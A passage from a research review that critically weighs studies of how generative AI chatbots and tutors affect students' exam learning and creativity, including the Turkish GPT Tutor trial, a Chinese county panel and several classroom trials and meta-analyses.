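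The school had already assigned students to classes at random. The researchers assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT, running on the language model GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but with different hidden instructions. These included the correct solution to each problem and common mistakes, and told the model to give hints without giving away the answer.

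The table shows average scores out of 100. Each AI group's score is the score of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's tool.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base (open chatbot) | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor (with safeguards) | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was about 5 points (d = −0.2), though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made practically no difference to exam scores. Its safeguards therefore prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more than students with a textbook, despite their much higher practice scores.

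Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, the chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time. The exam loss depended little on how often the chatbot had made mistakes on the matching practice problem, which suggests that confusion from wrong answers was not the main cause. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch" instead of working through the problems themselves. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. If mistakes did little harm, withholding the answers was probably the more important difference.

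GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones rarely make mistakes on school mathematics. Greater accuracy may not help students learn if they ask for answers, however. The study's estimates imply that an error-free GPT Base would have raised practice scores about as much as GPT Tutor did, but students would have had less reason to check the chatbot's work.

Students were also poor judges of what they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Both tools narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice but not on the exam. This is a reason to be cautious about Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI ideas brought the weakest story writers level with the strongest, because those writers did not write another story without AI.

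The Turkish results seem to contradict Kumar's results with word puzzles, where people did worse after AI guidance but not after seeing the answers. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Students who work out an equation learn a method they can use on the next one, but finding "cheese" for one word puzzle is little help with another, so people who were given the answer missed less learning. GPT Tutor could also respond to what a student had written, while Kumar's guidance was a fixed block of text.

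The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss lasted. Students might have caught up when they revised for a later test, or fallen further behind when the next topic built on this one.

### Undergraduates who could use ChatGPT as they liked

An open chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found learning gains in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone got the same short introductory reading on their topic. A randomly chosen half could use any generative AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on their computers. About 70% of this group used AI.

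Everyone then answered five questions about the topic without help. About a week later, they took a surprise test, again without AI, in which they answered ten more questions and wrote another essay on the same topic.

On the first day, students with access to AI answered 7.2 percentage points more of the questions correctly than students without it, who averaged 56.3% (d = 0.28). A week later, they were still ahead by 3.9 points (d = 0.21). Their first essays also scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, as rated by a language model and by graders who did not know which students had used AI. That gain could simply reflect ChatGPT's writing, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later also scored higher, by 0.24 standard deviations.

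These results are encouraging but not very secure. The gains a week later were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essay). Students with access to AI also broke the rules of the first test more often, and when the researchers excluded everyone who admitted doing so, the first-day gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15. No one was caught cheating or admitted to it a week later, so the smaller, later gain is probably the better estimate.

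Students with access to AI also spent about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4 points more on reading and searching than those without it. They enjoyed the task somewhat more, whereas students in the experiment by Mei and colleagues enjoyed a short creative exercise less with ChatGPT. Students may find help more pleasant with an unfamiliar technical topic than with inventing things.

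Contractor and Reyes then used the chat records to compare students by how they had used AI. They call it augmentation when students work with AI, mostly by asking for explanations, and automation when AI does the work for them. Of the students who used AI, 61% used it only for augmentation, 9% only for automation and 27% for both.

Students who only had AI do the work handed in by far the best first essays, 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI. A week later, their essays (−0.14) and test scores (−0.24) were slightly worse than that group's, but neither difference was statistically significant. Students who used AI as a tutor handed in first essays of ordinary quality but were still ahead on the test a week later (0.24).

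This fits the results from Turkey, but 9% of the AI users is only six or seven students. They also chose how to use ChatGPT. A student who has it write the whole essay may care less about the topic and might have remembered little anyway.

### Essays that stayed as varied as before

Contractor and Reyes also measured how similar the essays were, which few experiments on learning have done. They used embeddings to compare each essay with the others written on the same prompt in the same group. The average similarity was 0.788 for essays by students without AI and only 0.003 higher for essays by students with access to it. In the unaided essays a week later, the difference between the groups was 0.000.

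The first of these estimates is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.02. For comparison, essays on the same prompt were about 0.07 more similar than essays on the same topic with different prompts. The later estimate is less precise, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.03. It gives no sign of the lasting effect found in Liu's experiment, in which former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike after three weeks, but it can't rule out a small one.

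Contractor and Reyes suggest that AI didn't make the students' essays more alike because the prompts were open-ended. That can't be the whole explanation, since the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study were at least as open-ended and did become more alike. A likelier reason is that the essays would have been similar even without AI. The students were explaining the same facts from the same reading, and their essays resembled that reading (similarity of 0.814) even more than they resembled one another. Many students also used ChatGPT only for explanations. AI access raised the share of text that a detector classified as AI-generated by 22 percentage points, so most of the writing was still the students' own.

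The result is good evidence that access to ChatGPT doesn't homogenize every kind of student writing. It is weaker evidence about original ideas, because an essay on the barriers to carbon capture can be excellent without them.

### Thirty months of exams in a Chinese county

The largest study of AI and school learning, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), found much bigger losses. It followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. The local education bureau supplied homework scores, homework completion times and monthly closed-book exam results from as early as September 2022. In June 2025, students reported the month they first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then.

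The researchers compared how scores changed after students started using AI with how they changed over the same months among students who never used it:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

On a scale where 100 is the average for students not yet using AI, the exam scores of students who took up AI fell from about 100 to about 80 within six months, while those of non-users stayed near 100. The estimated effect is therefore a drop of about 20 points. Over the same period, homework scores rose by 18% and the time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45.

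The fall in exam scores was larger among students who used AI more, ranging from 5% among those who reported using it for up to an hour a week to 30% among those who reported five hours or more. Scores fell most in social sciences (27%) and least in Chinese (9%). The fall was also larger among younger students and among those who had been doing well.

Strömberg and colleagues think most of the users were having AI do their homework. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than even the fastest non-users, and got high marks. Users who still spent as long on homework as non-users scored about the same as them on exams. But the researchers caution against treating homework time as the cause of the 20% fall in scores. AI saved students only about 5–6% of their weekly study time, which seems too little to explain the fall unless homework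 is unusually valuable or students were also using AI for other schoolwork.

This comparison is much better than comparing users with non-users in June 2025, because it accounts for initial differences between them. Before the users took up AI, their scores were almost identical to the non-users' and moved in parallel. But students chose when to start. If a boy loses interest in school in March, he may begin using AI to get through his homework and also stop listening in class. The calculation would count his whole decline as an effect of AI. Random assignment prevents this because students who are about to lose interest are equally likely to be in either group.

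Strömberg and colleagues answer that such steep declines are very rare without AI. Only five students who weren't using it saw their exam scores fall by more than 20% over six months. Ordinary setbacks are therefore unlikely to explain the entire effect, though they could explain part of it.

The effect is also surprisingly large, at 1.4 standard deviations compared with 0.2 in Turkey. The researchers describe it as comparable to the 17% loss in Turkey, but they are comparing percentages of an average score, which can mislead. Averaging over many subjects reduces the spread of students' scores, which inflates the Chinese figure, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84 standard deviations, about four times the Turkish one. Months of AI use could do more harm than one practice session, but other causes could also explain much of a fourfold difference.

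The start dates raise a more specific doubt. Some students said they had started using generative AI in September or October 2022, and the researchers estimate that the earliest starters' scores had fallen by about 25% by early 2023. But ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022, and Doubao, one of the apps most popular with these students, came out in August 2023. Other generative AI existed before ChatGPT, but Chinese teenagers are unlikely to have been using it for homework. The students may have misremembered when they started, but that would not so easily explain why their scores fell so early.

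Few students reported starting that early, so this hardly affects the main estimate. It matters more for the entrance exams, where the researchers report losses of 24% for high school and 18% for college. These figures are for students who said they had used AI for at least two years by June 2025, which means they started by June 2023, when use was still rare.

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) found nothing similar in university grades. It compared courses whose work AI could easily do with courses where it couldn't, before and after generative AI became available. Neither the difference in grades between the two kinds of course nor the difference in how many students failed or withdrew changed significantly. This is only weak evidence against a loss of learning, because grades may stay the same if students learn less but hand in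 better assignments. Nobody could have detected a problem from the Chinese students' homework scores.

### A disrupted course and two small trials

In *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, Benedek and Sziklai (2025) tried to test AI over a whole course at Corvinus University of Budapest. They randomly divided an operations research class into two groups, only one of which could use AI in class and in exams. To be fair, they promised to give the lower-scoring group enough extra points to make the two averages equal.

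Although the university's ethics board and student council had approved the experiment, many students objected, complaining to the media and eventually to Hungary's state secretary for higher education. The researchers had to merge the groups for the final exam. They still concluded that uncontrolled AI use leaves students disengaged and with little understanding of the material.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. It lost its most useful comparison because the final exam did not have separate groups. The earlier exams allowed one group to use AI, so they did not measure what those students could do alone. A dispute of this size could also have affected how hard students worked. Benedek and Sziklai take the protests as a sign that AI has become indispensable to students. That may be true, but students could also reasonably object to having different exam rules from their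 classmates.

*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports two trials at Komazawa University in Tokyo that were smaller but had a cleaner design. A randomly chosen half of the students could use Google's chatbot, called Bard and later Gemini, during a lesson, and all the students were tested without AI 14 days later. In the first trial, 50 undergraduates learned to write an essay. On the later test, those who had been allowed AI scored 6.50 on average and the others 6.23. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6.

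In the second trial, 65 undergraduates learned to write references, the entries in a list of sources. This time, the students who had been allowed AI scored 5.98 and the others 7.54, a very large difference (d = −1.3). The researchers suggest that references follow strict and tedious rules, which tempts students to leave the work to AI, while essays don't. This is plausible, but the trials also involved different students and took place seven months apart. If the explanation is right, it is fairly good news for creativity, since students can easily look up the rules for references but have to come up with original ideas themselves.

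### Why the results conflict

The table puts the main results side by side, with negative numbers where students who had used AI did worse.

| Study | Help from AI | Test without AI | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Open chatbot for math problems | Same session | −0.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Tutor that gives hints | Same session | About 0 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Open chatbot for reading and writing | Same session | 0.28 |
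| Contractor and Reyes | Open chatbot for reading and writing | One week later | 0.21 |
| *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* | Open chatbot for essays | Two weeks later | No clear effect |
| *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* | Open chatbot for references | Two weeks later | −1.3 |
| Strömberg and colleagues (not randomized) | Whatever students chose | 6–10 months after starting | −1.4 |

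The timing of the test can't explain the pattern by itself, because open chatbots led to a loss in one same-day test and a gain in another. Timing may still affect the size of the result, since the gain at Middlebury seemed to shrink over a week and the losses in China took about six months to reach full size. A single session is also too short for students to miss material and then fall behind because later lessons depend on it.

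The type of tool matters. The best evidence is the Turkish experiment, in which the same model did harm with one set of instructions and none with another. Other structured tutors have also done reasonably well. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025) describes a trial in four high school classes that replaced some students' ordinary homework with GPT-4 sessions. Those students learned no less than the others, and one group learned more. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI math tutor helped students recover from mistakes. The most promising gains on a later test came when the tutor was part of a program that kept students practicing until they had mastered a skill, but even these gains were only marginally significant.

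But Middlebury's students gained with an ordinary chatbot, so the tool alone doesn't determine whether students learn. The task may have encouraged them to use it well. A student who must explain CRISPR has good reason to ask what it is, while a student with a math problem can just copy the answer. The Middlebury students also had a fixed 35 minutes and little else to do, so they spent most of the time AI saved them on writing reading instead. At home, students can spend that time on anything. Contractor and Reyes also make this point, and they don't claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

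How students use AI probably explains more of the conflict among findings than any other factor. Comparisons among students who chose their own approach are weak evidence, but some experiments have randomly assigned learners to receive encouragement or instructions to use AI as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes identified six such experiments, including the Turkish one. In four, this steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the other two gave students written guidance, which led them to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results. Advice alone may therefore be less effective than a tool that withholds answers.

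They also averaged the results of 14 other experiments that tested students without AI after they had learned with it, and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). In experiments, then, learning with AI doesn't usually reduce what students know. But many of these experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average may overstate the benefit of the chatbots students choose for themselves.

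*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that task type, study length, platform and model version did not significantly explain why results differed between studies. These categories may be too broad, since a study labeled "ChatGPT, problem solving" could involve students who asked for hints or students who copied every answer.

### From exam scores to creativity

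None of these studies scored students' work for originality, so the claim that AI weakens creativity through lost knowledge needs a further step. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose that knowledge of a subject affects creativity in it, and that AI affects creativity in no other way. Then:

change in creativity = *r* × change in knowledge

Both changes are in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between knowledge and creativity in the subject. If we assume that *r* is 0.3, the loss of knowledge from the open chatbot in Turkey would reduce creativity by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. An experiment would need about 4,400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. The Chinese estimate of 1.4 would imply a creativity loss of 0.42, which a teacher might well notice.

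The Turkish exam scores are not strong evidence that AI harms creativity. Anyone who cites them that way should, by the same reasoning, accept that the Middlebury students became slightly more creative in thinking about carbon capture, and their gains are not strong evidence of that either.

Whether lower exam scores suggest weaker creativity depends largely on what the exam tests. The Chinese monthly exams often repeat the kinds of question that students had for homework. A student who stops doing homework becomes slower and less accurate on those questions, but may have no fewer ideas. The entrance exams are somewhat closer to creative work, although the examiners still had a solution in mind. A mathematics problem may combine algebra and geometry without indicating which method to use, so students have to find an approach themselves. AI users' scores fell on these exams too. This drop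 is more worrying for creativity than the monthly results, but the evidence for it is weaker.

A week after using AI, Middlebury students wrote essays without it, and these improved most in their use of evidence and examples (0.35 standard deviations). Having more examples should make it easier for students to come up with their own arguments. But the graders scored accuracy, evidence, relevance, organization and style, and an essay could do well on all five while making the same argument as everyone else's.

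Exams that test facts also don't measure how much practice students lose in coming up with ideas. A student who has a chatbot choose the argument of a history essay could miss a lot of that practice and still learn nearly as many facts, so exam scores could understate the harm to creativity as easily as overstate it.

Researchers could test the link by adding two open questions to experiments like the Turkish one. After the exam, students could find as many ways as they can to solve a math problem on the topic they had just practiced, then list uses for a brick. If lost knowledge is the cause, students who had the open chatbot should do worse only on the math problem.

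## Classroom trials and studies with children

In most published trials where teachers built generative AI into their lessons, students produced more creative work. These trials supply most of the evidence against the fear that AI weakens creativity. But they mainly cover what students make over a few weeks with AI and an adult's guidance, and they show little about what students can do afterward without AI.

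### Children's stories and designs

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The role of generative AI in facilitating children's creative thinking*, searched seven databases for research on children, mainly aged 6 to 15, and found 22 studies with original data. Several reported that children came up with more varied ideas, told better stories or felt more confident about creative work. The paper is a scoping review, so it maps existing research and does not calculate an average effect.

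The stronger studies had a comparison group. In Türkiye, Kiziltaş studied 62 fourth-graders, aged about ten. Half of them got feedback and suggestions from ChatGPT on their creative writing, with a teacher guiding them. They then scored higher than the other half on confidence as writers and on a writing scale that covered originality.

Kim and colleagues studied 117 South Korean middle schoolers, aged about 14. The experimental group took a ten-session course in design thinking, a method in which students find out what a user needs before they design something. The group used AI to invent typical users and generate ideas. Their scores on a standard scale of creative problem-solving rose significantly, although that scale also covers feelings and motivation.

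In a third study, Pebriana looked at 58 Indonesian pupils aged about 10 to 12. Some used AI to plan, draft and revise stories, and the rest formed a control group. The AI users' stories became more original and more coherent. The AI helped more with planning than with drafting. Some pupils accepted its suggestions without thinking, and pupils who could barely read and write gained little.

In a small study with contrasting results, Horowitz-Kraus and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 children, aged six and a half on average, during five-minute conversations on creative topics. When the children talked with ChatGPT, their answers were less creative and brain networks involved in attention and self-control were less active than when they talked with a person. This is a reason for caution about having young children talk to a chatbot instead of an adult. The study can't show whether using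 ChatGPT is worse than working alone, because no child in the comparison worked alone.

Niu and colleagues do not claim that AI works, for several reasons. They did not formally assess the quality of the studies, which measured things too different to average meaningfully. Most of the studies were small and exploratory, few had a comparison group, none lasted more than four months, and some had not been peer reviewed. Niu and colleagues also suspect that trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

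The review team could not obtain 58 of the 127 reports it wanted to read in full. One of the 22 studies it included had teachers and professors rate lesson plans, so that study contains no creative work by children. A teacher, researcher or parent was in charge in every trial, so the review offers almost no evidence about children using a chatbot alone at home.

### Average effects across courses

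In *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2025) averaged the results of 59 experiments from 29 sources, most of them with university students. They define higher-order thinking as critical thinking, problem-solving and creativity. The table shows their main results. The rows on course length and self-regulation combine all three kinds of thinking.

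| Outcome or group | Results pooled | Average effect, g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All higher-order thinking | 59 | 0.61 (0.49 to 0.73) |
| Problem-solving | 16 | 0.75 (0.52 to 0.97) |
| Critical thinking | 20 | 0.69 (0.46 to 0.92) |
| Creativity | 23 | 0.44 (0.26 to 0.63) |
| Courses of up to 8 weeks | 15 | 0.49 (0.27 to 0.72) |
| Courses of 8 to 16 weeks | 31 | 0.76 (0.58 to 0.94) |
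| Courses of more than 16 weeks | 13 | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.55) |
| Students with high self-regulation | 31 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.05) |
| Students with low self-regulation | 25 | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.38) |

An effect of 0.44 on creativity would put the average student in the AI group above about 67% of the comparison group. This effect is larger than the 0.27 in the 28-study meta-analysis of creative tasks done with AI available. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI helps creativity less than the other two kinds of thinking, but the differences among the three could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

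The confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.73 is for the average effect across courses, and the effect varied a great deal from course to course. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in a new course could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.5. The positive average therefore doesn't guarantee a benefit for a teacher who starts using AI.

Effects were largest in courses of 8 to 16 weeks and smaller in both shorter and longer ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that students need time to learn to use the tools, but come to depend on them after about four months. Such dependence would support the concern about over-reliance, but the analysis compares different courses with different students rather than following the same students over time. Long courses may differ from short ones in subject, in teaching or in how strictly researchers tested the results,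 and there were only 13 results from the longest group.

The largest difference came from self-regulation, the ability to set goals, choose a way of working and track one's own progress. Students who were good at this gained about three times as much from AI as students who were not. That is roughly what one would expect if AI's main danger is that students stop monitoring their own work, though even the weaker group gained on average. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they decided which results belonged in which group, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

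*Can Generative AI influence creativity?*, the conference meta-analysis of 12 experiments, also found a benefit, but in students' self-ratings. Zhao and colleagues did not separate self-ratings from tests or judges' scores, so an unknown part of their 0.44 could also reflect how creative students felt. They also did not separate tests that students took with AI from tests they took without it. The figure is decent evidence that students do better, or feel more creative, in courses that use AI, but it can't show whether they become more creative themselves.

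### Fiction courses in Oregon

Bushnell and Harrison (2025), in *A New Muse*, tried to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of teaching students how to use it. They taught two online sections of an introductory fiction course at Oregon State University in spring 2024. Students wrote three scenes to the same prompt, about a character at work on the day something unusual happens. They wrote the first alone in week 7 of the ten-week term and the second in week 8 with ChatGPT, using it however they liked. Then they watched three short videos about writing with ChatGPT, took a quiz and wrote the last scene with ChatGPT.

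Thirty-one students completed all three scenes and agreed to take part. Two experienced writing teachers from outside the course rated each scene's creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who wrote it or how, then agreed on a score. Bushnell and Harrison published every student's scores, and the table gives the averages.

| Students, by score when writing alone | Alone | ChatGPT, no lessons | ChatGPT after lessons |
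|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 3.61 | 3.52 | 4.32 |
| Low, 1–3 (15 students) | 2.53 | 3.47 | 4.13 |
| Middle, 4 (7 students) | 4.00 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| High, 5–7 (9 students) | 5.11 | 3.33 | 4.89 |

Using ChatGPT without lessons made almost no difference to students' average scores. After less than 20 minutes of video lessons, students scored clearly higher with ChatGPT than when they wrote alone (d = 0.63). Nearly all of this gain came from students with low initial scores. Students with high initial scores dropped almost two points when they first used ChatGPT and regained most of that after the lessons.

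Bushnell and Harrison conclude that unguided use of ChatGPT flattens creativity, pulling weak writers up and strong writers down. Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without any AI. A student who scores 2 on one short scene may just have had a bad idea that day and will tend to do better next time, while a student who scores 6 may have been lucky and will tend to do worse. The published scores suggest that this effect is large, because students' scores on the scene they wrote alone were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the next one (about −0.06). Either ChatGPT wiped out the differences between writers, or a single scene is a very poor measure of a writer's creativity.

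The spread of scores is better evidence of flattening. The standard deviation fell from 1.20 when students wrote alone to 0.77 when they used ChatGPT without lessons, and no scene in that round scored above 5. Luck on the first scene would not explain the narrower spread. After the lessons, the standard deviation rose to 1.33, and one student earned the trial's only 7.

The effect of the video lessons is hard to judge because they always came last, when students were writing to the same prompt for the third time. The videos also taught techniques that would help students write without AI, such as splitting a prompt into parts, listing ten options for each part and looking for clichés. The trial would have been much more informative if another group had watched similar videos and then written without ChatGPT.

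It is also unclear how much of the final scene each student wrote. The instructors told students to do the writing themselves, but Bushnell and Harrison noticed that these scenes were closer in style to the earlier ChatGPT scenes than to the students' own work. Only eight students answered a survey at the end. Six thought the scene they wrote alone was their most creative, but the judges gave the highest average score to the scenes written after the lessons.

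### A Swiss workshop where ChatGPT wrote the first draft

*Writing with, without and against the AI* (Botturi, Cignetti and Demartini, 2025) describes a workshop at a high school in Italian-speaking Switzerland. Over three sessions, a class of second-year students competed with ChatGPT at writing short stories. Each student got a pair of cards showing an object and an action, and had to include both in the story. Six students wrote alone. The students in the Oregon lessons were supposed to do their own writing, but here five students made an outline, had ChatGPT 3.5 write the story and then refined it. The researchers added three stories written by ChatGPT alone.

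Twenty-one students from another class each read four of the stories. They slightly preferred those that students had written with ChatGPT, mainly because these were more consistent and engaging. The stories that students had written alone were harder to follow, and those by ChatGPT alone had less to do with the readers' own lives. When asked to guess who had written each story, readers attributed ChatGPT's own stories to a boy or girl of their age about three quarters of the time. They were more likely to attribute the stories that students had written alone to a professional writer.

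Students wrote only six stories alone and five with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT wrote three by itself, so one very good or bad story could change the averages, and the readers' slight preference means little. Students who wrote alone said they struggled to choose words, describe characters, keep a consistent style and finish on time. Those who used ChatGPT said they struggled with the outline, with getting the AI to do what they wanted and with fine-tuning its text. They were also happier with their stories than the students who wrote alone.

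Botturi and colleagues think such a workshop teaches students more about handling a chatbot than about writing. This seems right, at least for drafting. The five students who used ChatGPT still had to invent a character, a problem and a solution, which is a good part of the creative work. They got less practice at the things their classmates complained about. This hardly matters over three sessions, but a student who writes every story this way for three years might never have to decide how a character talks. The students didn't write a later story without AI, so the workshop provides no evidence about whether missing that practice harms them.

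### Paper clips, first alone and then with ChatGPT

*Beyond the AI hype* (Habib, 2024) describes a study by Habib and colleagues in which college students took a standard creativity test, the Alternative Uses Task. They listed uses for a paper clip, first without any technology and a month later with ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, they listed more varied and more detailed uses, but the AI's ideas tended to repeat across the group. Experiments such as Doshi and Hauser's have found the same combination of better individual work and less variety across the group.

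All the students said ChatGPT was helpful for brainstorming, and only 16% preferred to brainstorm without it. Still, some called it "the easy way out." Others described a "fixation of the mind," or trouble thinking of their own ideas after seeing the AI's.

Every student worked on the same object, a paper clip, first alone and then with ChatGPT, so some of the improvement could come from having already thought about it. A list made with ChatGPT is also weak evidence of the student's own creativity. Habib warns of possible harm to creative thinking skills and confidence. The students' remarks make that worth investigating, but testing it would have required a final round without ChatGPT.

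### Programming with less variety

Two trials in programming classes reported that students' work was less creative with AI. Bešlagić (2026), in *Student creativity in the age of AI*, ran an experiment with 20 final-year students at a secondary school in Sarajevo, Bosnia and Herzegovina, ten in the International Baccalaureate program and ten in the national program. Half of each group could use ChatGPT or similar tools. Everyone had 90 minutes for three Java programming tasks, the last of them open-ended.

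The AI users wrote programs that worked better, but they scored lower on creativity. In the International Baccalaureate groups, correctness averaged 3.6 with AI and 2.6 without it, and in the national groups it averaged 2.8 and 1.6. Both AI groups averaged 1.33 for creativity, compared with 3.11 and 2.89 for the groups without AI.

These numbers support the concern less strongly than they appear to, because the creativity score is closer to a measure of variety than of good new ideas. A program scored well if it contained many different elements, used several kinds of approach and differed from the other students' solutions. Students who all get the same tidy, standard program from a chatbot will therefore score badly, although a programming teacher might be quite pleased with it. As evidence about variety, the results fit the experiments on homogenization well.

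The AI users also finished in 15 to 25 minutes, while the others used nearly all of their time. Bešlagić notes that the extra hour may have given students without AI more chance to explore. It seems at least as relevant that the AI users had more than an hour left but did not try anything else. Their instructions included tips on writing prompts, but they had no particular reason to continue once the programs ran.

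Bešlagić had five students per group and did no significance tests. One person did all the scoring. The files had codes instead of names, but the codes contained "AI" or "NAI," so the scorer could easily have worked out which students had used AI. This is a serious weakness because the study's main result depends on judgment.

Stoyanova, Stoyanova-Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Programming Education*, found a similar pattern at Plovdiv University in Bulgaria. Nine first-year engineering students, in two groups, built desktop applications with and without ChatGPT. The researchers varied the order, so practice can't explain the difference, as it might in the Oregon study. With ChatGPT, students worked faster, but their projects were less creative and their code was harder to read. They also relied more on ready-made solutions and worked together less.

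The drop in teamwork may help explain the drop in creativity. When a chatbot can answer each student's questions, students have less reason to argue with one another about what the application should do, and those arguments produce some good ideas. This is only a guess, and nine students in two groups produce too few projects to test it. AI doesn't always reduce teamwork. Niu and colleagues describe a Chinese art course in which 18 children used an image generator to show one another what they had in mind, which helped them agree on a design. The researchers' worry was that groups would follow the AI's pictures too closely.

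### Why the gains may be smaller than they look

The trials with good results share some weaknesses, and most of these would make AI look more helpful than it is.

A classroom study with 31 pupils in each group often compares just two classes, so any difference between the teachers, or between the classes' moods that month, looks like an effect of AI. If differences between classes account for a tenth of the variation in scores, the 62 pupils provide only as much information as about 16 pupils assigned individually.

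Some trials have no comparison group at all. In one that Niu and colleagues include, 20 Indonesian fifth-graders played a science game that ChatGPT adapted to their answers. The researchers reported a normalized gain of 0.76. This measure is:

normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

On average, the children gained about three quarters of the points they could have gained. However, children who take a similar test twice, with lessons in between, usually improve anyway.

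A comparison group can isolate the effect of AI only if both groups get equivalent lessons. Ten sessions of design thinking could make teenagers better at solving problems even if they never used AI, so the comparison group would need the same ten sessions, perhaps with the teacher instead of the AI inventing the typical users. Similarly, pupils who get comments from ChatGPT on every draft may improve because they get more comments. This matters less to a teacher who has no other way to get every draft read than to a school choosing between chatbots and a writing tutor.

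Novelty can also raise scores temporarily. A competition against ChatGPT is more exciting than an ordinary writing lesson, and Botturi and colleagues found that it motivated the class. Excitement doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the shortest courses in the analysis by Zhao and colleagues didn't show the largest effects. But effects were smaller in courses of more than 16 weeks, which is consistent with some of the excitement eventually wearing off.

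The most important weakness of these studies, for judging whether students lose creativity, is that researchers often measured the results while students had AI's help. In an Indonesian trial with 120 middle schoolers, one group made digital stories with ChatGPT and image generators, and the other used ordinary digital tools. The AI group scored higher for the originality of its stories and for its pictures. The higher picture scores are unsurprising because an image generator had drawn the pictures. Niu and colleagues recommend that teachers who try AI also track what pupils can create without it.

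Finally, unsuccessful trials may never get published. Suppose that AI lessons raise creativity by a modest 0.2 standard deviations, and that many researchers test them with 30 students in each group. Only about one trial in nine would find a statistically significant benefit, and those trials would report an average effect of about 0.64. If only those trials were published, readers would think the lessons were about three times as effective as they are.

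The meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues shows some sign of publication bias. They excluded unpublished work, and a standard test for missing studies was close to significant (p = 0.066). They conclude that publication bias is unlikely to have affected the results much, which is rather optimistic because such tests often miss real bias. The average effect on creativity is probably positive but smaller than 0.44.

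### What the teachers did

In the trials that went well, teachers mostly limited AI to certain parts of the work. The Korean students used it to understand users and think of ideas, and the Turkish pupils got its comments on their drafts. In Oregon, the instructors wanted students to consult ChatGPT before and after writing, "taking its suggestions but not its writing." In Sarajevo, by contrast, students could have AI do the whole task, and the Swiss study was designed so that ChatGPT wrote the draft.

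The Oregon instructor also showed students how to disagree with a chatbot. In one video he asked ChatGPT for ten interesting, realistic characters, rejected some, asked for changes to others, and sometimes connected a suggestion to something in his own life. In another he pasted in a passage of student fiction and asked ChatGPT to identify one bland spot and suggest ten ways to improve it. He then chose among the suggestions and wrote the new version himself. Afterward, students had to write at least 300 words comparing their two attempts with ChatGPT.

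Not all students refine an AI's answers without being taught to. Niu and colleagues describe a Korean study of 15-year-olds in which high performers kept refining the AI's answers, while low performers tended to accept the first one. Teaching low performers to send more follow-up requests might help, but the habit may be as much a result of ability as a cause of it, because students need some idea of what a good answer looks like before asking for a better one.

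This may be why timing matters. The Oregon students had already spent seven weeks on description, character, conflict and point of view before they used ChatGPT for class. Habib similarly recommends that students first practice creative thinking alone. Neither study tested a different order, so this advice is sensible but has little direct evidence to support it.

The evidence that guidance makes the difference is fairly thin. Among these trials, only the one in Oregon compared guided with unguided use, and there the guided scene always came last. The children's trials all had adult guidance, so they can't show what would have happened without it. Experiments on subject knowledge offer better support. In four of the six that Contractor and Reyes identified, steering students toward using AI as a tutor raised their later test scores. It is reasonable to expect a similar benefit for creative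 work, but nobody has shown it with a test that students take alone.

Botturi and colleagues suggest that students ask a chatbot to point out passages that could be better and propose changes, and never just ask it to "improve the text." Students would then compare the resulting versions in class. This leaves the decisions with the student, but it only works if the student already has a fair amount of control over the writing process. They acknowledge that younger students may not have that control.

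## Student writing before and after ChatGPT

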